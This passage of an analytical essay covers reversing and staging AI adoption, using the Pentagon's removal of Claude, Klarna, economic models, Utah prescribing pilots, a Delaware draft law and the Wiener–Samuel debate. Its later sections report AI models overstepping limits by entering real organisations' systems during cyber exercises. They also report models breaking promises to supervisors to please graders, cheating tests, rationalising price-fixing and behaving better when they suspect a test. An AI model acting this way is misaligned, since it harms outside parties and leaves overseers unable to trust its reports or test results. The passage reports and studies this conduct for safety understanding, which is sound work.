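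CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the Pentagon would consider exemptions only for critical operations with no viable alternative. This is sensible in a war, but it means that the more an operation has come to depend on a system, the stronger its case for keeping it.

The removal went faster than the more pessimistic estimates. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September, 28 weeks after the ban, that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved months earlier. Michael led the department's side of the dispute and had reason to present the transition as a success. He didn't say what the 90% measured, and the last 10% may have been the hardest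 to move.

Several things made the move easier than it might be for another organisation. The order came from the top, and one official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Other suppliers were ready, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* lists seven companies whose products the department later agreed to bring onto its secret and top-secret networks. The department also had little formal authority to take back from Claude. Kahn describes Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting on its own, and it had no connection to weapons.

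The department was mostly replacing one AI with another, so its 28 weeks are weak evidence of how long a return to people would take. Only a few tasks went back to people, such as searching large datasets, which some staff began doing by hand in Excel. The official who described this change considered it wasteful. Doing Claude's work by hand would probably have required far more staff, since its main job was to get through more intelligence reports than analysts could read.

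The department concluded that it needed backups. In March, Michael told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" and that he needed redundancy. In September he said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several suppliers should make the next removal easier, and it protects the department if one company changes its terms or falls behind. It protects less against an error that all the models share, so the department would also need people who can still do the work.

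The legal dispute is unsettled. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting but left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 25 September that a federal appeals court in Washington had sided with the department in a separate case. The judges split two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one. Even if a win for Anthropic lifts the ban, the department might not return to Claude, because it has rebuilt much of its work around other models and would face a second round of removal costs.

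### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, did give some work back to people, after months of saying that AI had let it cut more than a thousand jobs. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was recruiting people for customer service again because relying on AI had led to "lower quality".

Klarna's return to human agents was limited. Customer Experience Dive reports that the chatbot still handled two thirds of all enquiries, and that Klarna credited it with an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat problems. Klarna seems to have kept AI for most conversations and added people where quality mattered more, which may be sensible.

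The cost of the change is unclear. Siemiatkowski had earlier told CBS News that AI would save $40 million in a year, the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer-service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. If the company had given up even a quarter of that saving, it would have spent an extra $10 million a year on people, plus the cost of recruiting and training them.

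Klarna had several advantages over a chain that wants to take back control of its rotas. Customer-service conversations are mostly independent of each other, so a person can take over one enquiry without redesigning the rest. Klarna had bought much of this work from outside suppliers and could do so again. Those suppliers still had trained staff because other companies were paying for human customer service. If the whole industry had switched to chatbots a few years earlier, Klarna would have had to train many of the new people itself.

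## Handing over in stages so that harm shows while it can be undone

Klarna could bring people back fairly easily because it had never handed all of its customer service to AI. An organisation can plan for such a reversal by handing over in stages, giving a system more authority only after it has passed a set test at the previous level. Economists disagree about how fast to move, and two of their models support nearly opposite advice.

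### The case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be so harmful that everyone would want to give it up, but some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to. Nobody knows at first whether this disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

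A sector should switch once this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > μ·λ·η·[O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)·N/(ρ − G)].

N and O are yearly output with the new and the old technology, growing at rates G and g. On the right, μ is the current belief that the disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a sector that is stuck, which is the old output it gives up plus the amount by which the damage (δ times new output) exceeds the new output, with future years discounted at rate ρ.

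Suppose the new technology produces 1.2 where the old one produces 1, and the damage would be 1.5 times output. The other values come from Acemoglu and Lensman's example, with ρ at 4%, g at 2%, G at 2.6%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. These values make the bracket about 93. If μ is 20%, the expected loss is 0.46 a year and the gain is 0.2, so the sector should wait. Once μ has fallen to 8%, the expected loss is 0.19, less than the gain, so the sector should switch. In the model, μ takes 21 years without a disaster to fall that far.

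The sector could also switch at once, rather than after a long wait, if a good fallback cut the chance of getting stuck from 50% to 10%, because the expected loss would then be 0.09.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's full example, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector on the best path. If it grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, it takes almost 60, because a more powerful technology also does more damage, and when its benefits keep growing that fast, a few years' delay loses little. The example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so by their formula nobody switches for the first 18 years in the slower-growing case. That makes the figures a poor guide for a rota tool that saves money in its first week.

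In this model, unregulated firms switch too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. The wrong sectors may also switch first if the most harmful uses are cheap for the firms that adopt them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each use by the difference between the damage to society and the damage to the firm, or barring the most harmful sectors from switching until a set date.

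### The case for going faster

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024) drops this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit b per unit of use and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so a society that doesn't use AI learns nothing.

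If people can undo adoption, full use in the first period is worthwhile when

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0,

where w is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result while people are finding out. The last is the later benefit, which they collect only if AI has proved safe, since otherwise they stop. This holds for μ below (1 + w)b/(d + wb). (The January 2024 version of the paper misprints a sign in that fraction.)

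If people can't undo adoption, they can't go below the first period's level of use, even if that use turns out to be harmful. The table gives the best level of first-period use when b = 1, d = 3 and w = 0.9.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learn from use, can undo | Learn from use, can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

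At 35%, using AI in the first period has an expected loss of 0.05, but it is still worthwhile because the information gained is worth more than that. If adoption can't be undone, the best level of use falls by more than half, but not to zero.

The two models therefore differ mainly on whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use. Gans calls learning while waiting "lab learning" and thinks it works well for drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI, since a laboratory can't reproduce that. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may speed up learning and leave the question to future work. The models mostly agree on reversibility, since both imply that more caution is needed when adoption is hard to undo.

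### Which model fits which decision

If 200 rivals are already using an AI manager, a chain can wait a year and learn from their mistakes without putting its own staff at risk. This works only if other chains go first, so society as a whole can't learn by waiting.

Both models also count a lack of reported harm as evidence that the system is working well. That is reasonable for spoiled stock but wrong for hiring, where good applicants who were rejected stay hidden however long or often the system is used. The employer has to set up a way to check for them before it hands over any decisions.

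| Decision | How the harm becomes known | Can the firm undo it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf prices | From use, within days | Yes | Use it widely and watch sales |
| Rotas | From use, if somebody checks | Yes, while managers can still write them | Start with as many branches as people can check |
| Rejecting applicants | Only if the firm interviews some of them | Rarely, for the applicant | Set up the interviews first |
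| Dismissals | From replaying old cases, then slowly from new ones | Often too late for the worker | Keep human approval for a long time |
| Dropping a supplier | From use, perhaps after the supplier has closed | Not always | Test on past orders and delay the step |

In Gans's model, reversible adoption tends to be all or nothing, because each extra unit of use provides as much information as the last. In practice, extra use often adds less. In the sampling example, head office checks 200 decisions a day, and a system running in all 400 branches makes about 100 harmful decisions before head office catches one. Eight branches also produce 200 decisions a day, so head office would learn just as fast from running the system only there, with only two harmful decisions before the first is caught.

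Beyond eight branches, checking limits how much can be learned, so using the system in more branches increases the harm without adding knowledge. The exception is harm that appears only at scale. For example, using the system in eight branches would never reveal that a bakery could fail because every branch dropped it in the same month.

### Six parts of a staged handover

A plan for the chain's rotas could look like this.

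1. Limited task: the system writes rotas in eight branches that head office has picked at random. It doesn't handle overtime or dismissals.
2. Test for promotion: it gets more branches after 3,000 checked decisions without serious harm, provided that the reviewers have also caught most of a set of planted errors.
3. Limit on losses: it can't change a shift at less than 48 hours' notice, and it stops if a branch's wage bill is more than 5% away from the forecast.
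4. Trigger for demotion: two serious harms in any batch of 1,000 checked decisions put it back under a manager's approval the same day.
5. Fallback: the managers in those branches still write some rotas by hand.
6. End date: its authority lapses after six months unless a named director renews it.

The chain has to choose the numbers before it starts, because afterwards people will want to explain away whatever happens. By the rule of three, a system that passes all 3,000 checks could still do serious harm once in 1,000 decisions. The test is strict even so, because a system that does serious harm once in 5,000 decisions would fail it 45% of the time. The checks take only 15 days, which could miss Christmas and the August holidays, so the plan also needs a minimum period.

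The trigger for demotion can demote a good system by chance or miss one that has become more harmful. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, a trigger of two harms in a batch of 1,000 would be set off by chance in only about one batch in 200. If the rate rose to three in 1,000, each batch would have an 80% chance of setting it off. A trigger of one harm would react sooner but would demote a good system after about one batch in ten.

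An end date helps most with the decision delay, because somebody then has to justify continuing a system, rather than gather evidence and persuade those in charge to stop it. If Robodebt's authority had lapsed a year after its full launch, the government would have had to decide whether to continue in September 2017, two months after fresh warnings. It might well have renewed the scheme anyway, relying on the Ombudsman's report. Collingridge's advice to choose options that are easy to correct supports all six parts, though none of them works if people treat it as a formality.

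### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from the start-up Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a health questionnaire and upload photos of their face. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and a clinician must prescribe any other drug. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the system has issued them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

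The largest change comes with the 101st patient, who can receive a prescription that no physician has seen. The table shows what a clean record would prove, assuming one prescription per patient. The weekly sample of 20 is an invented figure.

| Record with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible, if physicians catch every error | The same, if they catch half | Chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 error at least once |
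|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| First 500 patients | 0.6% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 20 a week for 26 weeks | 0.6% | 1.2% | 41% |

After the first stage, the system could still be wrong for three patients in every hundred. A clean record would rule out gross failure, such as often confusing acne with another condition, but would provide almost no evidence about rare errors.

An error also reaches more people in the third stage. Suppose the system treats 1,000 new patients a week by then and gives 1% of them a wrong prescription. That is ten patients a week, and a weekly sample of 20 would include one of them about once every five weeks. About 50 patients would be affected before a physician saw the first case. In the first stage, the physician could have stopped the same error before it reached the pharmacy.

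Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. That is lab learning in Gans's sense, and if those tests were sound, another 100 patients add little to the estimate of the error rate. Those patients are more useful for finding differences between the tests and real life, such as badly lit photographs or patients who don't mention another medicine they take. A physician who sees only the same photographs and answers as the system won't detect that omission, even over many cases with no apparent errors.

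Patients report back every week, so if 50 people signed up each day, the first stage could end in two days, before anyone had been asked how the treatment was going. Requiring a minimum time as well as a number of patients would be safer.

Most of the other parts of a staged handover are in place. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the launch, though the state can extend it. Nolla may not use the exemption for anything outside its approved proposal, and its terms of service may not limit its liability for harm caused by the system's output. Under the agreement, the exemption is not an endorsement by the state. The fallback is also strong, because clinicians are available by video or phone around the clock and take over patients who don't improve. Acne is a suitable condition to start with, since patients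 can usually stop using a bad cream easily.

Utah kept an earlier pilot running after doctors objected to it. In the pilot, Doctronic's system recommends whether to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because it was still in its first stage, with a physician approving every renewal.

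That was a reasonable answer about April, but it didn't settle what would happen in the next stage. The letter says the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but gives no figures for them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 renewals that a physician would have questioned. Some may be ordinary disagreements between doctors, and the sample was small. The figures also came from the company's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

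The board's protest may have had some effect later, since its members took part in developing the acne pilot.

### Delaware's company run by an AI agent

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft law, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would put an AI agent in charge of a whole company, which it calls an artificial intelligence company. The company has one owner, and its manager must be software that acts "without routine human supervision". The version dated 2 June 2026 has no bill number or named sponsor, so it was not yet a bill before the legislature. To pass, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house.

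A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, decides which companies to admit. The applicant has to describe the risks, list the laws it wants to be exempt from, plan how it would wind the business down, and swear that it can switch the agent off. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and an agency that enforces one of the listed laws can refuse the exemption.

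The secretary of state sets the minimum capital the company must hold. If the minimum were $200,000 and the company owed $300,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $200,000 in cash or near-cash assets. In return, the owner is generally not liable for what the company does, except in cases such as fraud or letting it work outside its stated purpose. But another clause requires the owner to pay in more money whenever capital falls short, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, that clause could make the owner liable for a $2 million judgment against the company. The draft has no rule for which clause takes precedence.

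The rules on records are strong. The agent has to document every action, and the company has to keep its records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial. The law would also presume that the company knows any fact its agent holds, so the owner of a shop like Andon Market would find it hard to argue that its AI manager had forgotten its own handbook. However, the records the state collects would not be public, so other firms and researchers would learn little from them, which weakens the main argument for learning from use.

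Before doing business with anyone, the company must disclose who owns it, that its owner has limited liability, that the state doesn't endorse it, when the trial should end and where to complain. The draft lets it trade only with a "counterparty", defined as an organisation, not an individual. Taken literally, this rules out shoppers and probably employees, so Andon Market could not operate under the draft. This may be a drafting mistake, because its disclosure rules mention consumer complaints.

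The official in charge can suspend the company immediately, and needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it is breaking the law, harming the public or about to do either. The owner can appeal to the committee but can't seek ordinary judicial review. These rules would keep the decision delay short. The detection delay could still be long, because the draft relies on complaints and the company's own reports, and doesn't require anyone to check a sample of decisions.

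A court can also dissolve the company, for example because it has too little capital or has gone 30 days without an AI agent. The owner has to run the business while looking for a new agent. People can therefore take over for a month, but after that they risk losing the company, so they would need a different legal form to keep doing the work themselves. It is odd that a law for testing whether AI can be trusted with a business makes it risky for people to take the work back permanently.

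Each trial must finish within 24 months, and the law expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last trial. If the state takes the full six months allowed for setting up the programme and a trial runs until the programme closes, the report could arrive after the law expires, too late to help legislators decide whether to renew it.

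The draft therefore limits the task, the money and the time, but it has no stages. The agent runs the company from the first day, as Luna did.

One objection to the plan is that a co-author headed a firm involved in building it, and so may have an interest in easy admission and light duties. The quick deadlines, confidential records and limited liability give some support to this worry. But the plan also includes a power to suspend a company at once, with little right of appeal, which a lobbyist would not ask for. Outsiders with no stake in the programme should still set the minimum capital and the tests, because the draft leaves the most important numbers to officials.

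### How staging fails

The early cases may be easier than the later ones. Suppose a system errs in 0.1% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. A trial of 500 easy cases has a 61% chance of finding no errors. If a fifth of the cases are hard after promotion, the error rate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for easy cases. Fadul hopes to extend Nolla's system to patients as young as 13, and sees promise for AI in radiology and urinary infections. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that AI can handle any of these, so each new kind of case should start at the first stage. The same problem arises in a supermarket chain if the first branches are run by managers who volunteered.

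Companies also have a commercial reason to promote a system early. Nolla charges $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each prescription (both invented figures), a review costs $7.50, more than the patient's first monthly payment. Such a company loses money on new patients until oversight loosens, and Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that Utah's new pilots could eventually work without human review. The company may also get several attempts at the test. A system that errs in 1.2% of cases has a 30% chance of handling 100 cases without an error, but a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Regulators can prevent this by counting every attempt and having someone other than the company's staff judge the results.

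The system in use is sometimes not the one that passed the test. Delaware's draft would let an owner change the agent's abilities and training after admission, as long as a summary in the company's operating agreement remained correct. A summary such as "a language model trained to manage a shop" would remain correct through many changes of model. After a switch like the one at Andon Market, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

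Restarting the test after every update would be safest, but a three-month test would never finish if the designer releases a new version every two months. A quicker method is to run the old cases through the new version and have people review only those where the answer has changed. If 15 out of 500 differ, the review takes an hour or two. This doesn't test the new version on situations the old cases don't cover, so the new version should also go back to a small number of branches for a while.

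The last failure is a demotion rule that nobody uses, like the lateness rule in Luna's handbook. People will probably ignore a rule for demoting an AI manager too, since each harm has its own explanation and the staff who would have to take over are busy elsewhere. The manager who approved the last promotion may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. An automatic trigger removes some of this discretion, but somebody still has to record the harms that set it off.

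A chain could also practise removing the system by putting a few branches back on hand-written rotas for a week every three months, even when nothing has gone wrong. This would measure how long removal takes, so the chain wouldn't have to guess. If the first exercise takes two days to organise and the fourth takes two weeks, the chain is becoming more dependent on the system, and it should restore its ability to run on hand-written rotas before it gives the system any more branches.

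## Whether designers keep control of the systems they build

A chain that hands decisions to an AI manager in careful stages can limit what the system may do and check what it has done. But if the system learns to favour the wrong applicants, usually only the designer can retrain it, so the chain's control depends partly on how much control the designer has.

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed about whether designers keep control of the systems they build in a 1960 exchange in *Science*, taking opposite views. Samuel, who worked at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and Wiener's main example was learning programs of this kind.

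### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. He explained that the simplest game-playing program scores each move by a fixed formula, which assigns points for things like captured pieces and mobility. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights in the formula would have best fitted the wins, and uses them in later play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could clearly beat its programmer.

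He concluded that the makers of such machines do not have "completely effective control" of them. The programmer chose the factors but not the final weights, so he may not know what a particular move is for.

In checkers the worst result is a lost game, but Wiener expected armies to use learning machines too. These would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

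Samuel replied four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his argument. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out that someone has not put in. (Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a fuller version of this sentence, which names Wiener as holding the contrary view.) In Samuel's view, the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified, and it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

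This objection works well against Wiener's argument from slavery, one of several he made. Wiener said that slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can be completely both. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave's intelligence is a problem for his master because the slave has interests of his own. If a checkers program has no interests of its own, getting better at checkers won't make it rebel.

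Samuel's reply doesn't refute the argument about learning, which doesn't rely on machines having a will. Everything a program does may result from what the programmer put in, but the programmer may still not know what it will do, or approve of it. Someone who multiplies two 50-digit numbers on a computer supplies everything that determines the answer without knowing what it is. One view in a collection by the magazine Creative Computing (1977), which falls between the two men's positions, is that a computer that thinks or learns does so because of its program, but the programmer can't accurately predict its behaviour.

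Wiener's argument also has a gap, because a designer can lose to a program and still control it. Samuel could have switched his program off or changed its factors whenever he liked. The practical issue is whether the remaining control is enough to prevent serious harm, and in checkers it obviously was.

Samuel and Wiener were closer in their views on machine will than their exchange suggests. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the danger came from machines embodying our own stupidities, not from any independent will. Wiener also told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness", a human failing.

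Samuel never changed the view he stated in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), that AI was no threat and that some problems ought to be delegated to machines. In his later comments he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. That was a fair judgement of what computers had done by 1981, but it is weaker evidence about later machines, especially since Samuel's main criticism of the 1952 paper was that Wiener had underestimated what computers would be able to do.

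### What changes when a model is trained

Samuel's program started from factors that a person had written down, but nobody writes such a list for a language model. Its designers choose the text it learns from and set up processes, called graders, that score its output. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The designers specify how to score the output and adjust the numbers, but they don't write out how to handle a late employee or a rude email. Samuel's claim that a machine can't act until someone has instructed it how to proceed is therefore no longer true in the sense he needed.

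The rest of his position still holds, but it is not very reassuring. Suppose a designer trains a system to assign shifts, using a score that falls by 1 point for every dollar of wages and by 50 points for every complaint. Two employees on the same wage could take the unpopular closing shift. The first complains 40% of the times she gets it, and the second 5%. The expected complaint penalty is 20 points for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the system learns to give the shift to the second employee every time.

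The system takes advantage of people who don't complain, although nobody told it to. Samuel could call this a subsidiary intention, derived from the designer's scoring rule. Wiener could say that a designer who never thought of it had lost control of the outcome. Both would be right. Samuel's point helps a court decide whom to blame but doesn't protect the employee who closes the shop every night.

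### The parts of a designer's control

Control over a trained system has four parts, and a deployer holds some of each except the training.

| Part | Designer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what is wanted | Writes guidelines and decides what graders reward | Writes the system's instructions and limits its permissions |
| Training it in | Chooses the data and adjusts the model | Usually nothing |
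| Checking that the model learned it | Tests before release and monitors use | Replays old cases and samples real decisions |
| Changing or withdrawing the system | Retrains, restricts or retires the model | Changes the instructions or stops using it |

In the closing-shift example, the training worked perfectly but the specification was wrong. Training can also fail when the specification is right, as when a designer states clearly that a system must be honest but the training rewards it for finishing the task.

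A designer has much more power than a deployer to change a model, because one update can fix a fault for every customer, though it can also give them all a new one on the same day. A designer that has let people download its model can't withdraw the copies they already have.

Checking for faults matters most in practice, because a designer that doesn't know about a fault has no reason to retrain the model, even if the designer is good at retraining. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about whether designers' checks work.

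### Faults that designers caught

Designers have found some faults that a model might hide. OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research built tests for what OpenAI calls scheming, in which a model pretends to share its designer's aims while pursuing different ones. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that models from several companies behaved in ways consistent with scheming in controlled tests, and that an early method reduced this behavior.

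Anthropic had also noticed reckless behaviour in some of its models and described it in its published reports on them. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had searched for users' credentials while working on a task.

These findings are evidence that designers keep some control over a model after training. But they cover only faults that the tests could detect. A model with a fault the tests can't detect passes them and goes on sale, so a list of known faults can't show what share of all faults designers catch.

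### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's tests missed a serious problem in a later model, Claude Mythos 5. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident and changed the explanation.

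All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. Four models were involved, in seven runs that each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

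In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It then tested this explanation by restarting runs partway through and changing the evidence the model saw. Given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless in pursuing its task and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

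The other models did somewhat better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When given more clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised the system was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

The results fit both Samuel's view of will and Wiener's view of control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between models. The models were pursuing a purpose people had given them, but they still did things their designer neither wanted nor foresaw.

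Checking was the weakest part of Anthropic's control. Its pre-release testing did not reveal a problem this severe because no exercise had combined signs of simulation, signs of reality and the lack of a permitted solution. The fourth incident happened in January, but staff found it only in August, while preparing records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 records, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

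Anthropic also could not find a single root cause in the training. But it found that biased reasoning had generally declined in later models and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Designers can thus reduce a fault without knowing its cause, but it is then harder to predict when the fault might return.

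Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack a computer. It also found that its safeguards for released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A supermarket therefore has little reason to fear that its rota software will break into another company's computers.

The tendencies behind the hacking are more relevant to managers than the hacking itself. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after earlier calling it unethical. An AI manager that has to cut the wage bill could reason the same way about a worker's sick leave, and its explanation might not reveal this. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the biased reasoning misled it. Anthropic says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's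 own statements, and an area manager reading the system's reasons for a dismissal should be equally careful.

A second set of tests makes it harder to blame everything on the configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. With only 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but even 11% is too high to call the behaviour a fluke.

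Anthropic responded with better monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, a month after the first disclosure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The decision delay was very short compared with that of the public bodies that ran Robodebt or the Dutch benefits system, and most of the time before the response had been spent detecting the problem.

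### Models that learn to please the grader

A designer usually checks a model by giving it tasks and scoring the results. This works badly if the model has learned to do whatever it predicts will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the designer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the designer's aims.

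The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same work, and the researchers measured

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite.

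The gap would be near zero if the model ignored both authorities, or if the documents had only drawn attention to honesty, since both copies had read about honesty. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader against the other authority.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during one training run. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish the task without that tool.

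| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that honesty would score well, the late version broke its promise in 9% of cases, compared with 24% for the early version. A designer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

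The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, the largest gap always matched the party the model had been trained to flatter. In a model that had learned to cheat on tests for reward, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports a much smaller change in a second model trained to cheat. Redwood Research, which had trained both models, had already judged that the second had a weaker tendency to cheat.

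These figures don't show how often a released model breaks promises. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the upward trend appeared in only some tests. The researchers chose documents over plain instructions partly because a capable model may recognise an instruction about graders as a test.

If the finding does carry over, it weakens designers' control in two ways. A high score on an alignment test would no longer distinguish a model with good goals from one whose goal is a high score. Retraining a model after it misbehaves may also teach it only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting, and either kind of model would score better on the next test.

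A deployer could face the same problem. Suppose an AI manager can predict which decisions head office will check, perhaps because head office always checks on Mondays. If the system makes a harmful choice in 0.1% of the decisions it expects head office to check and 5% of the rest, and head office checks 2% of all decisions, the checks will show a rate of 0.1% while the true rate is 4.9%. Head office can easily prevent this by picking the sample at random after the system has made its decisions, so that the system can't predict which ones will be checked.

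### Models that suspect a test

Designers can't use that remedy before release, because every case is then a test and a capable model may notice. Højmark and colleagues describe an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. They picked the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a designer who scored that answer would have learned only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

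If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it may misbehave far more often unobserved than it does in testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios a designer gives it and misbehaves in 3% of all the scenarios. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, 3% is a good estimate of how often it would misbehave unobserved. If suspicion made it behave perfectly, all the misbehaviour came from the other 5% of scenarios, and it misbehaved in 3/5, or 60%, of those.

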